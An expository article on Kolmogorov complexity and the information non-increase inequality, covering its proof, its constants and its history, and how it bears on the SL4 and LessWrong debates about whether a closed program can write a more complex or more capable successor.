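# The algorithmic information bound on program outputs and self-written successors

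## Measuring a program by its shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and stops. It is the central quantity of algorithmic information theory, the branch of theoretical computer science that measures the information in a single object, such as a text, an image file or a program's source code. Three people reached the idea independently in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff wanted to assign probabilities to the outcomes of an experiment with an unknown mechanism, and Andrei Kolmogorov wanted a theory of information that did not rest on probability. Gregory Chaitin submitted his first two papers on the subject in 1965, as an 18-year-old undergraduate.

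By an early theorem of the field, when an algorithm turns one string into another, the complexity of the result exceeds that of the original by at most the length of the algorithm's own description, plus a constant. Since programs are also strings, the theorem seems to imply that a program working without outside data can never write a successor more complex than itself. Whether it does imply this, and how much that would matter, depends on details that the short statement leaves out. Throughout, complexity means description length, not skill or intelligence. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play is short, though it would take impractically long to choose its first move.

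### The universal machine

A machine is any fixed procedure that receives a string of bits and either prints a string and halts or runs forever. If machine V prints x when given p, then p is a description of x on V, and the complexity of x on V is the length of its shortest description. This measure is nearly useless on its own because it depends so heavily on V. On a machine that copies its input to its output, every string's complexity equals its length, while a machine with a particular novel stored inside it can print that novel from an empty input.

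A universal machine, one that can imitate every other machine, rescues the definition. Its input has two parts: a program v that spells out how some machine V works, and then an input for V. The universal machine U reads v and does to the rest whatever V would have done. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, likens this to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program. A description of k bits on V becomes a description of k + |v| bits on U, where |v| is the length of v. Writing C for complexity in this first, plain version,

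C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |v| for every string x.

The term |v| does not depend on x. If V is also universal, the same argument works with the machines swapped, so the complexities of a string on the two machines differ by at most a constant, the length of the longer translator. This is the invariance theorem. Mathematicians write O(1) for such an additive constant, which depends on the machines but not on the string.

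Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, expect the constant for two natural programming languages to be several thousand bits or even several hundred, which is small compared with the roughly 100,000 bits of a long novel. They also concede that a suitable choice of machine can make the complexity of any single string as small or as large as one likes, so calling one string simpler than another is meaningless without specifying the machine. Statements about complexity are therefore about infinite families of strings, along which the constant stays the same while other terms grow.

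A short loop can print a string of a million zeros, and the only part of the loop that depends on the length is the count, which takes 20 bits in binary. If the string instead records a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits prints it, and the best one can do is to store the whole string after a print instruction. Shen and colleagues propose betting that if the results of 80,000 coin tosses are saved as a 10,000-byte file, no compression software that existed before the tosses will shorten the file by more than 10 bytes, because the chance of that is below 2⁻⁸⁰ for any one compressor.

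A string can look patternless and still have a short description. The lecture notes *Kolmogorov Complexity* (2002) include the string 0110 1010 0010 1000…, which has a 1 in position n exactly when n is prime. A short program can therefore print its first million bits, and it is about as long as the program that prints a million zeros.

### Joining two programs

Proofs in this field constantly join programs end to end, but the boundary between plain programs can be ambiguous. If 0, 01 and 10 are all valid programs, 010 could be 0 followed by 10 or 01 followed by 0. Marking the boundary, for instance by stating the length of the first program in front, takes extra bits.

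Bauwens and Shen (2011), in *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity*, note that the plain complexity of a pair can exceed the sum of the two separate complexities by a logarithmic term. The extra bits specify where one string ends and the other begins, which the separate complexities don't count. The paper includes a counting argument for the gap. Cutting each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits at any of n places gives n·2ⁿ pairs. Some pair must therefore have complexity of at least n + log₂ n, while the complexities of its two pieces, which total n bits, add up to at most n + O(1).

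The remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs, also called prefix programs. The machine reads such a program bit by bit, with no end marker, and must halt on its own after the last bit. No halting program can therefore be the beginning of another, because the machine would already have stopped at the end of the shorter one. Levin and Gács introduced the resulting measure in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010). From here on, the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x on a fixed universal machine of this kind. The invariance theorem holds for K as it does for C.

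Joining now costs nothing that grows. A machine reads the first program until it halts, starts on the second, and prints both results, so

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y) + O(1),

where K(x, y) is the complexity of the two strings as a pair.

Requiring programs to be self-delimiting limits how many of them can be short. Suppose the machine reads coin tosses in place of a program. A particular program of k bits appears at the start of the tosses with probability 2⁻ᵏ. No halting program is a prefix of another, so at most one can appear, and these probabilities sum to at most 1. In particular, the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x is at most 1. The plain bound C(x) ≤ |x| + O(1), which comes from storing x whole, therefore has no counterpart for K. If K(x) ≤ |x| + c held for every x and some constant c, the 2ⁿ strings of length n would contribute at least 2⁻ᶜ to the sum for every n, and the sum would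 be infinite. A self-delimiting program has to convey the length of what it stores as well as the content.

### The cost of naming a number

Let L be the number of binary digits of a whole number n, so L is at most log₂ n + 1. Writing down these digits is not enough to specify n to such a machine, because the digits don't mark where they end.

One fix is to write every digit twice and finish with 01. The machine reads two bits at a time; 00 and 11 stand for digits, and 01 means stop. This takes 2L + 2 bits, about twice the length of the number itself. A better code doubles only the digits of the length. It consists of L in binary with each digit doubled, then 01, then the digits of n unchanged. The machine decodes L, reads exactly L more bits, and halts. For n = 1,000,000, L = 20, which is 10100 in binary, so the code takes 10 + 2 + 20 = 32 bits.

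In general L has at most log₂ L + 1 binary digits, so the whole code takes at most

L + 2 log₂ L + 4

bits. For n of 2 or more, L is at most 2 log₂ n, and therefore log₂ L ≤ log₂ log₂ n + 1. Putting in this and L ≤ log₂ n + 1 gives at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 7 bits. The decoding routine is the same for every n and adds only a constant. Hence

K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + O(1).

Shen and colleagues also encode the length of the length, which reduces the second term to log₂ log₂ n and adds a still smaller third term. The total can't be reduced to log₂ n + O(1) for every n, because 2^(−K(n)) would then be at least a constant times 1/n. Since the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, the sum of 2^(−K(n)) would be too, but it can be at most 1.

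The bound is an upper limit, and some numbers fall far below it. The number 2^1,000,000 has 1,000,001 binary digits, but a program that prints it needs little more than the exponent, which fits in 32 bits. Most numbers of that size have no such short program.

### Complexity when something is already known

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x when the machine also receives a string y. If y equals x, a fixed copying program prints x, so K(x|x) = O(1). The program can always ignore y, so K(x|y) ≤ K(x) + O(1). As one use of this idea, Shen and colleagues suggest measuring the share of a novel's information lost in translation as the complexity of the original given the translation, divided by the complexity of the original.

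Self-delimiting programs join in this setting as well. A machine can run a program for y, and then, with y in hand, run a program that produces x from y:

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y) + O(1).

Knowing y can shorten the shortest program for x by at most K(y) bits, up to a constant, since x can be produced by running a program for y and then a program that computes x from y. The program for y must come first because the second program may be self-delimiting only for a machine that already has y.

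For the pair there is an exact formula, which Levin found and Chaitin also discovered:

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x | y, K(y)) + O(1).

The condition includes K(y) as well as y because a shortest program for y provides both, y as its output and K(y) as its length. K(y) has to be stated separately because no general method computes it from y.

### Few strings are simple

There is 1 string of length zero, 2 of length one, 4 of length two, and so on, which makes 2ᵐ − 1 strings shorter than m bits. Each, used as a program, prints at most one string, so fewer than 2ᵐ strings have complexity below m.

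This count implies that, among the 2ⁿ strings of length n, the fraction with complexity below n − c is less than 2⁻ᶜ. For example, fewer than one in a thousand 100-bit strings have complexity below 90. The bound also justifies the claim about the million coin tosses, since the chance that the result's complexity is more than 20 bits short of a million is below one in a million.

The same count shows that, for any bound m, only finitely many strings have complexity at most m, so every infinite set of strings contains members of complexity higher than m. This holds even when every member looks trivial. The string of n zeros, for example, has complexity K(n) + O(1), which grows without limit as n increases, though extremely slowly.

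### No algorithm computes K

Suppose some algorithm computed K. Then a program could go through all strings in order and print the first with complexity above N. Apart from a fixed part, the program need only contain N, so its length is at most log₂ N + 2 log₂ log₂ N + O(1). For large N that is far less than N, so the program would print a string that no program of N bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no algorithm computes K.

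The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). An algorithm can run all programs in parallel for longer and longer and lower its estimate each time a shorter one prints x. The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but the algorithm can't tell when, because a shorter program may still be running. (With a cap on the number of steps, the search ends, but it finds the time-bounded complexity, which is a different quantity.) Lower bounds are harder to prove. Chaitin showed that any formal theory whose theorems are all true can prove "the complexity of x is greater than n" only for n below some constant that depends on the theory. Shen roughly estimates that this constant is at most 100,000 for the usual foundations of mathematics. So although a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000, no proof from those foundations will establish this for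 that string.

### A program's length is not its complexity

A program is a string, so it has both a length and a complexity, and the two can differ greatly. If we add a comment (text that the machine skips) of a million zeros to a 10,000-bit program q, the padded program is 1,010,000 bits long. Its complexity barely differs from q's, because "q, followed by a comment of 1,000,000 zeros" describes it completely in K(q) + 32 + O(1) bits.

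Filling the comment with a million coin tosses instead leaves the program's length unchanged but raises its complexity to about a million bits or more, since anyone who has the program can read the tosses off it. All three programs still do exactly the same thing when they run, because the machine never uses the comment. Their complexity is therefore a property of their text rather than their behaviour.

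A program's length gives an upper bound on its complexity. If q is self-delimiting and halts, a machine can run it, record the bits it reads, and print the record, so K(q) ≤ |q| + O(1). If q is also a shortest program for its output, then K(q) = |q| + O(1). Otherwise q would have a much shorter description, and a program that reconstructed q from that description and ran it would produce the same output while being shorter than q, which is impossible.

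## The inequality and its proof

Let f be a computable function from strings to strings, meaning that some program carries it out, and let x be a string on which that program halts. Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1).

K(f), the complexity of the function f, is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the text of a program computing f. Infinitely many programs compute f, and printing any one of them is enough. K(f) is small for a function that reverses the order of the bits in its input. It is large for one that replaces each Russian word with an English word, since every program for it has to contain the dictionary in some form.

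### The decoder

The proof builds a single machine, D, which reads a tape of bits from left to right and never goes back. D works as follows.

1. It runs the universal machine U on the tape. U reads bits until it halts, at which point it has read one self-delimiting program, q, and printed the text of a program for f.
2. It starts U again from the next bit. U reads a second program, p, and prints x.
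3. It runs the text from step 1 on x, without reading any more of the tape.
4. If that run halts, D prints the result, f(x), and halts.

Let q be a shortest program for f and p a shortest program for x. The tape holds K(f) + K(x) bits. It needs no marker between the two programs, because U stops by itself at the end of q.

D is a self-delimiting machine too, since it halts without reading past the last bit of p. U can therefore imitate D in the way it imitates every machine of this kind, after reading some fixed string of s bits that specifies D. That string, followed by q and p, makes U print f(x), so

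K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + s.

The proof uses only the fact that q and p exist, so it works even though no algorithm can find either of them in general.

Chaitin, in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), used nearly the same machine as D to bound the complexity of a pair of strings. In the last step, his machine prints the two results as a pair, whereas D runs one on the other.

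Merging the first two steps gives a stronger bound. A single program can print both the text for f and the string x, so K(f(x)) ≤ K(f, x) + O(1). Suppose x is a string of 10,000 coin tosses and f appends that same string to its input. K(x) and K(f) are each about 10,000, so the original inequality allows K(f(x)) to be as high as about 20,000. But K(f, x) is only about 10,000, and so is K(f(x)), because f(x) is x written twice.

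### The constant

The s bits describe only D, the four steps above. We fixed D before choosing f or x, and it receives both as data on the tape. A more complicated f makes q longer and a more complicated x makes p longer, but D stays the same. One value of s therefore works for every f and x, although s depends on the universal machine.

The theorem gives no estimate of how large s is. Chaitin's universal computer uses a numbered list of all machines. It reads zeros until it reaches a 1, then imitates machine i, where i is the number of zeros it read, so the constant for machine i is i + 1. If writing down D takes 300 bits, D could be near position 2³⁰⁰ on the list, making the constant about that large. The inequality would still be true but useless for any string that could physically exist. Writing the position in binary with a self-delimiting code cuts the constant to a few hundred bits.

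One can also go to the other extreme and build D into the machine. Start with any universal machine V and define a new machine U that reads one bit first. If the bit is 0, U treats the rest of the tape as V would. If the bit is 1, U carries out the four steps of D, using itself to run q and p. U is universal because V is, and by construction

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + 1

for every f and x, when K means complexity on U. The cost of describing D hasn't disappeared, since it is now part of the machine.

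### One function, many inputs

If f stays the same while x varies, K(f) is a fixed number and can join the constant:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c_f.

Textbooks usually state the inequality in this form, often for the plain complexity C. Shen and colleagues prove it in a few lines. They define a machine that runs the universal machine and then applies f to its output, so any description of x on the universal machine is a description of f(x) on the new one. By the invariance theorem, the shortest description of f(x) on the universal machine is longer than the shortest on the new machine by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

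*Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) includes the version for functions of several strings:

K(f(x₁, …, x_k)) ≤ K(x₁) + … + K(x_k) + c_f.

Every input adds its complexity to the right-hand side, including random bits or outside data that a program receives while it runs. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* gives a conditional version, K(f(x)|y) ≤ K(x|y) + c_f, for someone who already has a string y.

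The constant c_f depends on f, which is easy to forget. Only finitely many functions have K(f) below any given number. So if an argument uses a different function for each x, no single constant covers all of them, and the inequality must include K(f) as a separate term.

### The plain version

With plain programs, the fixed-function form costs nothing extra, since there is only one program to read. When f varies, the machine has to find the boundary between the description of f and the description of x. Putting the length of the first description in front, in the doubled-digit code, solves this and gives

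C(f(x)) ≤ C(x) + C(f) + 2 log₂ C(f) + O(1).

For a 10,000-bit description of f, the length has 14 binary digits, so the marker takes 30 bits.

The inequality needs some logarithmic term. Let f_y be the function that maps x to the pair (y, x). Its complexity is C(y) up to a constant, so without the logarithm the inequality would imply that the complexity of a pair never exceeds the sum of the separate complexities by more than a constant. This is false by the counting argument in the previous section.

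When two descriptions are concatenated, only the first needs to be self-delimiting, because the second ends where the tape does. Bauwens and Shen use this to bound the plain complexity of a pair by K of one string plus C of the other. The same reasoning gives C(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + C(x) + O(1), where K(f) already includes the logarithmic overhead of making the description of f self-delimiting.

### Why the function has to be computable

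Let g(n) be the first string of length n, in dictionary order, whose complexity is at least n. There always is one, because fewer than 2ⁿ strings have complexity below n. The definition of g is perfectly precise. If a program computed it, the inequality would give

n ≤ K(g(n)) ≤ K(n) + K(g) + O(1) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + K(g) + O(1).

If a program computed g, K(g) would be a fixed number, so the right-hand side would grow only about as fast as log₂ n and would eventually fall below n. Therefore no program computes g. The proof of the inequality fails for g at the first step, because D needs the text of a program that computes g and no such program exists.

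By the same calculation, a program that computes g correctly for just one value of n must have complexity at least n − K(n) − O(1). The number 1,000,000 can be specified in 32 bits, so a program that turns 1,000,000 into g(1,000,000) needs at least 999,968 bits, up to an additive constant. Such programs exist, but each must contain nearly the whole answer.

An algorithm can approximate g, as it can K, but the inequality shows why it still can't compute g. The algorithm runs every program shorter than n bits for t steps. Its guess, g_t(n), is the first string of length n that none of them has printed. As t grows, the guess changes only finitely many times and ends at g(n).

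Each guess is computable from n and t, so its complexity is at most K(n) + K(t) + O(1). Once the guess is correct, its complexity is at least n, and therefore

K(t) ≥ n − K(n) − O(1).

Every number of steps large enough to reach the right answer has a complexity close to n, so the search takes longer than any number with a much shorter description. For n = 10,000 and a constant of a few thousand bits, it takes more than 2^(2^1,000,000) steps, because that number can be described in a few dozen bits plus a constant. Telling someone when to stop the search would give them about n bits of information.

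The function may not halt on some inputs. The inequality covers only the x on which it halts, and D needs no advance information about which those are.

### A function that contains its output

For any string y, however complex, there is a computable function that ignores its input and prints y. Call it k_y. A fixed procedure can turn y into a program for k_y by putting a print instruction in front, and running k_y on an empty input gives y back. So K(k_y) = K(y) + O(1). Applied to k_y, the inequality becomes

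K(y) ≤ K(x) + K(y) + O(1),

which is true for all strings and places no limit on y.

Some computable function f turns a one-bit string x into *War and Peace*, because any information missing from x may be in f. The inequality therefore limits what f and x can produce together. It restricts the output of f only when we know something about K(f), for instance that f is short or that we fixed it before seeing x.

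Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, starts from an identity that makes the same trade-off explicit. Up to a constant,

K(x) = min over T of [K(T) + K(x|T)],

where T ranges over machines. One extreme is to put all of the information in T, and the other is to let T be a simple universal machine and put it all in the input. There are also divisions in between that follow some structure in the data. Vitányi's example is a series of observations of heavenly bodies, where the first part of the description holds the laws of gravity and the parameters of the observation, and the second holds the measurement errors. In a smaller example, a machine contains a pattern of two digits and receives the number 13, which tells it how often to repeat them.

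### What a transformation can lose

The inequality has no counterpart in the other direction, because the drop from K(x) to K(f(x)) has no upper limit. A function that erases its input and prints a single 0 has a tiny K(f), and it maps every x, however complex, to a string of almost no complexity. A string of a million coin tosses, for example, becomes a single 0.

Less drastic functions lose information at a steady rate. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, takes a table of random decimal digits and replaces each digit with the last digit of its square. The digits 0 and 5 don't change, and the other eight form pairs that give the same result. For example, 4 and 6 both become 6. A random decimal digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The replacement loses one bit in eight cases out of ten, so on average 2.52 bits per digit remain. The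 complexity of a table of 1,000 digits typically drops from about 3,320 bits to about 2,520.

Nothing much can be lost if f is reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. A program for f can then serve to undo f. Given f(x), run f on all possible inputs in parallel until one of them yields f(x); that input must be x. The search procedure is the same for every f, so the inverse function has complexity at most K(f) + O(1). The inequality, applied to the inverse, gives K(x) ≤ K(f(x)) + K(f) + O(1), and with the original bound

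|K(f(x)) − K(x)| ≤ K(f) + O(1).

Shen and colleagues give examples of reversible operations on strings, such as swapping all zeros and ones or inserting a zero after every bit. Inserting the zeros doubles the length of the string but changes its complexity by at most a constant. They conclude that the amount of information in a text does not depend on how one encodes it.

### A thousand bits stretched to a billion

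Suppose a pseudorandom generator f expands a seed of 1,000 coin tosses into a billion bits that look random. Say K(f), which includes the output length, is 5,000 bits, or about 600 characters of source code.

We can describe the seed by writing it out after a self-delimiting code for its length. The number 1,000 has 10 binary digits, so the code from the previous section needs 8 + 2 + 10 = 20 bits, and K(x) is at most 1,020 bits plus a constant. The complexity of the output is then at most

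1,020 + 5,000 + O(1) = 6,020 + O(1).

With a constant of several hundred bits, this is less than 7,000 bits. A billion real coin tosses would almost certainly have a complexity no more than 20 bits below a billion.

If different seeds give different outputs, counting gives a useful lower limit on the output's complexity. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outputs, and fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ strings have complexity below 980, so fewer than one seed in a million gives an output that simple. The bound for reversible functions, K(f(x)) ≥ K(x) − 5,000 − O(1), is useless here because its right-hand side is negative. For someone who already has the generator, the upper limit falls to 1,020 bits plus a constant, because the conditional version of the inequality leaves out K(f). The counting argument also holds for conditional complexity, so for nearly every seed, the billion bits contain almost exactly as much information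 relative to the generator as the seed did.

An ordinary compression program would probably leave the file at its full size. Finding the short description would require recognising the generator and recovering the seed, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds to try. Gács remarks in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that pseudorandom sequences have very low complexity and so aren't random, and that useful definitions of pseudorandomness rely on the number of computing steps instead.

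K does not account for running time, which Kolmogorov called an important disadvantage in his original paper. He observed that for some objects with very short programs, every short program requires "computations of a thoroughly unreal duration", and he planned to study how program length depends on the time allowed.

### Small objects

The inequality is informative only if f(x) is longer than K(x) + K(f) plus the constant. If x is a 50-bit string, K(f) = 100 and the constant is 300 bits, the bound is 450 bits. A 400-bit output has a complexity of at most roughly 400 bits, whatever process produced it, because a program can store the output directly, so the inequality rules out nothing in this case.

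From the start, Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about 1100. He wrote that he had designed his theorem for quantities of information so large that the constant is negligible. For a program of 10 million bits, a constant of 1,000 bits is an error of 0.01%.

### Where the result comes from

Kolmogorov's 1965 paper, first published in Russian, does not state the inequality but contains everything needed to prove it. Its fundamental theorem is a form of the invariance theorem. In a footnote, Kolmogorov applies this theorem to a method of programming that ignores the extra information it receives, and concludes that K(y|x) ≤ K(y) + O(1). If the method instead applies f to the output, the same argument gives the inequality for a fixed f. Kolmogorov also covers a reversible case by noting that complexity changes by at most a constant when the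 objects are renumbered computably.

Chaitin's 1975 paper uses self-delimiting programs and gives the explicit constant. The inequality is not among the twelve basic identities in its Theorem 3.1, but it follows almost immediately from the paper's definitions.

Levin's *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)* (1974), which people tend to associate with the principle, instead concerns the information that one object carries about another. Levin wrote in the abstract that he had proved that this information does not grow under random and certain other processes. According to Vereshchagin (2019), the paper stated the inequalities for infinite sequences without proofs, which he supplied in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*.

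It is unclear who coined the name "information non-increase". Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses it for the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f). An earlier survey, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004), uses it for Levin's kind of result, which concerns the information that one string has about another, and credits Levin with "information non-growth". Gács's lecture notes, which he has revised over many years, also have a section called "Information non-increase".

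The name is somewhat misleading for the inequality about K. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* similarly says that transforming x "does not increase its information content", which leaves out K(f). That term can matter a great deal, for example when f prints y regardless of its input. McCabe (2008) kept the term when he cited the theorem in a mailing-list discussion about whether a machine can output a more complex machine. He wrote that the complexity of a computable function's output must be less than the complexity of the function plus that of the input plus a small constant.

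## The view that a closed program cannot write a more complex successor

A program is closed if it receives no input and no random bits while it runs. Suppose a closed program p prints a successor, meaning the text q of another program, and then halts. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

and one constant c works for every p. It makes no difference how long p runs or what it does before it prints.

The bound K(q) ≤ K(p) + O(1) follows from the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1) if we take x to be p and f to be the interpreter, the function that runs a program's text and returns what it prints. The same interpreter runs every program in a language, so K(f) is fixed and becomes part of the constant. The program p counts only once, as the input, because the interpreter is the transformation that produces q.

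The previous section cut the constant to one bit by building a decoder into a universal machine. Building in the interpreter works the same way, so on a suitable machine no closed program writes a successor more than one bit more complex than itself. The constant can't be zero, because a machine can copy itself with a higher model number each time, a counterexample that McCabe quotes and accepts.

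The bound holds even for a program that runs a very long search. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ artificial organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth, and prints the one with the highest score. We would expect the organisms to become more intricate over time, but the winner is no more complex than the code that specifies the tournament, because running that code is one way to describe the winner.

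A short program can print a list of all million-bit strings, and almost every string on the list is far more complex than the program. The bound still holds, because the successor has to be the output by itself, and the instructions that single it out are part of p. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the universe, which might take only 500 bits to specify through its physical laws. Specifying the Earth alone takes far more, because the description must also include its location in the universe.

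The condition that p halts is necessary. The previous section's search for the first string of length n with complexity at least n never halts, and its guess can eventually become much more complex than the program, but its output never shows that the guess is final.

### Programs that read their own source

A program cannot exceed the bound by studying and improving its own text, although it can obtain that text. A quine, for example, prints itself without reading any file. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, his second recursion theorem. For any program r that takes a text s and an ordinary input x, there is a program e that takes only x and does exactly what r does when s is the text of e.

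1. For any two-input program w, let d(w) be the text of the program "run w, with w itself as the first input". A fixed routine writes d(w) from w.
2. Let h be the two-input program that receives w and x, computes d(w), and runs r on d(w) and x.
3. Let e be d(h). On input x, e runs h on h and x. Then h computes d(h), which is e, and runs r on e and x.

If r just prints s, then e is a quine. If r edits s by some rule and prints the result, e writes an edited version of itself. Each step applies a fixed procedure to r, so

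K(e) ≤ K(r) + O(1).

Giving a program complete access to its own text therefore adds only a constant number of bits to its length. If e needs no ordinary input, it is a closed program, and the same bound applies to its successor.

A machine could also give every program a copy of its own text when it starts. The successor is then a fixed function of p, "run p with p as data", so only the value of c changes. If a program's text includes a comment of a million coin tosses, the program can copy that comment into its successor. The successor will have a complexity of about a million bits or more, as the parent does.

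In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) doubts that a system can model itself fully. He argues that the model would fill the system's memory and leave no room for results, and that any external memory would become part of the system and need modelling too, leading to an infinite regress. John Case's web page *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot that avoids the regress. The robot has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a board, so it can read its own program in the mirror and copy it onto the board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot doesn't need to contain a copy of the copy. Kleene's construction uses working memory in place of the board. Yampolskiy's regress applies to a machine that has to model everything in its memory, including the model, but a program needs only its own text to rewrite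 itself.

A program can also simulate itself before making changes. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a quine-like construction to build a program that runs its own source code inside an embedded virtual machine. They point out that this proves only that such programs exist, not that current language models work this way. The simulation is part of the computation p performs before printing q, so the bound stays the same.

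### Text, behaviour and skill

One could object that K(p) is the wrong measure, since comments and unused code add to the complexity of a program's text without affecting what the program does. An alternative is B(p), the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour as p. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* states the successor bound using B(p).

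A program that does other work besides writing its successor needs a signal for when to write it. In a formal model by Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, the signal is the input −1, according to Yampolskiy. This input is the same for every program, so it adds only a constant. If p prints q on input −1, and p* is the shortest program with the same behaviour as p, then p* also prints q on input −1. Now consider the program "run p* on −1, then run the program it prints on whatever input arrives". It behaves like q and is only a constant longer than p*, so

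B(q) ≤ B(p) + c.

For a program with 10,000 bits of code and an unused comment recording a million coin tosses, this limit is much tighter than the one from K(p), because it excludes the comment.

The bound fails if we measure a program's complexity by S(p), the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as p on some task. Suppose the task is a quiz of a million yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin tosses. The parent stores all the answers but replies "no" to every question, so it gets about half right. On input −1 it prints a successor that looks up the answers and gets them all right.

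A tiny program that always replies "no" scores as well as the parent, so S(p) is tiny. But anyone with a perfect program could recover the coin tosses by asking it all the questions in order, so S(q) is close to a million bits. Measured by S, skill has risen by nearly a million bits in one step. The proof of the bound on K does not carry over to S, because the shortest program with the parent's score doesn't have to print q. K(q) ≤ K(p) + c still holds, since the parent's text already contained the answers.

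### What Mahoney, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky concluded

In June 2008 Mahoney asked SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of greater-than-human intelligence, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system repeatedly improves itself, including its ability to make improvements. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) lists four arguments for its possibility and four against. The first one against is "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity," where a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Taken literally, this claim leaves out the additive constant in the bound.

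Mahoney's definition of self-improvement nearly requires a closed system. He excluded agents that receive outside information about how to improve, and also genetic algorithms, which change programs at random and keep those that do best on a test the programs didn't choose. Five days later, he added that the parent must be the only judge of its children. He considered letting a program play chess against randomly altered copies of itself, with the loser dying. This would produce strong players, but improvement would end once they had solved chess. The example uses random bits, so it isn't closed in the sense used here. In September, Mahoney wrote that self-improvement must not use any external information that wasn't available at the start.

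Yampolskiy also argues against recursive self-improvement (RSI) on the grounds that an agent that could reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. He gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R can't solve a problem X, but can solve it after modifying its own code. The modification could be part of solving X, so R could solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption.

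This proof depends on what "can solve" means. If it includes writing a successor and running it, the parent in the quiz could answer every question from the beginning, and improvement is impossible by definition. If it means answering directly, the parent gets half the questions right and the successor gets all of them right. Yudkowsky dismisses this kind of reasoning by comparing it to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

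Yampolskiy also compares self-improvement to a perpetual motion machine, which would violate conservation of energy, and says others have "similarly" argued that a Turing machine can't output one more complex than itself. The comparison is weak because complexity isn't conserved, since a program of any complexity can print a successor with almost none.

Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system without a source of true randomness can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity, but he rejects the conclusion that it can't improve itself. He argues this by examining the best available link between complexity and ability, which comes from the halting problem.

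Let H be a program that correctly decides, for every program of at most m bits, whether it halts. Anyone who has H and m can run all the programs that halt, collect their outputs, and print the first string not among them. This string has complexity greater than m, and therefore

m < K(H) + K(m) + O(1).

A solver for all programs of up to m bits thus needs a complexity of nearly m bits. By the successor bound, a closed program p can't write such a solver unless m − K(m) is at most K(p) + O(1). This limits what its successors can do, no matter how long they run.

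But Yudkowsky argues that becoming more complex doesn't necessarily make a program better at the halting problem, since adding random bits would also raise its complexity. He adds that real solvers would not come close to the limit. He expects that a 500-state Turing machine would get nowhere near solving the problem for all machines of up to 500 states, and he would be astonished if one managed it for all machines of up to 50. A program far below its limit can write a much better solver that is no more complex than itself.

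### The 2023 argument about prediction

Anton, who posts on Twitter as @atroyn, published a more explicit argument in 2023. *Contra Anton* quotes most of it before replying. Anton's argument has the following steps.

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the state of the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest string that expresses it.
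3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world more accurately. It expresses more of the world's complexity, and so it must be more complex itself.
4. This must be so because a simpler program that predicted equally well would contradict the assumption that the original was the minimal expression of intelligence at its level.
5. For recursive self-improvement, a program p₁ has to print a better predictor p₂, so K(p₂) must be greater than K(p₁).
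6. This is a contradiction.

The last step drops the constant from the successor bound. The bound allows K(p₂) to exceed K(p₁) by up to c bits, so there is a contradiction only if a better predictor must be more than c bits more complex. The argument also assumes that better predictors are more complex and that the parent is the shortest program that predicts as well as it does, and neither assumption follows from the bound.

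#### Must a better predictor be more complex?

A better predictor need not be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* treats a predictor as a function from observations to predictions. A short program can specify an approximately ideal reasoner, which starts with a prior over hypotheses and updates it correctly. A poor reasoner makes errors, and specifying which error it makes on each set of observations can take almost any number of bits. Poor reasoners can therefore be extremely complex, yet they all predict worse than the short program.

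A commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred points on the path and draws straight lines between them, while the other computes a parabola from the ball's initial position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. If each point has two 16-bit coordinates, the stored points take 3,200 bits. The parabola needs five numbers, or 80 bits, plus a short formula, and it is more accurate between the points. The commenter also mentions a program that uses several megabytes of incorrect data, which add to its complexity and make its predictions worse.

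Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that very simple predictors can learn arbitrarily complex sequences of bits. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it always predicts the next bit correctly. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns a sequence that starts with a long string of coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. It gets about half of the tosses wrong and everything after them right.

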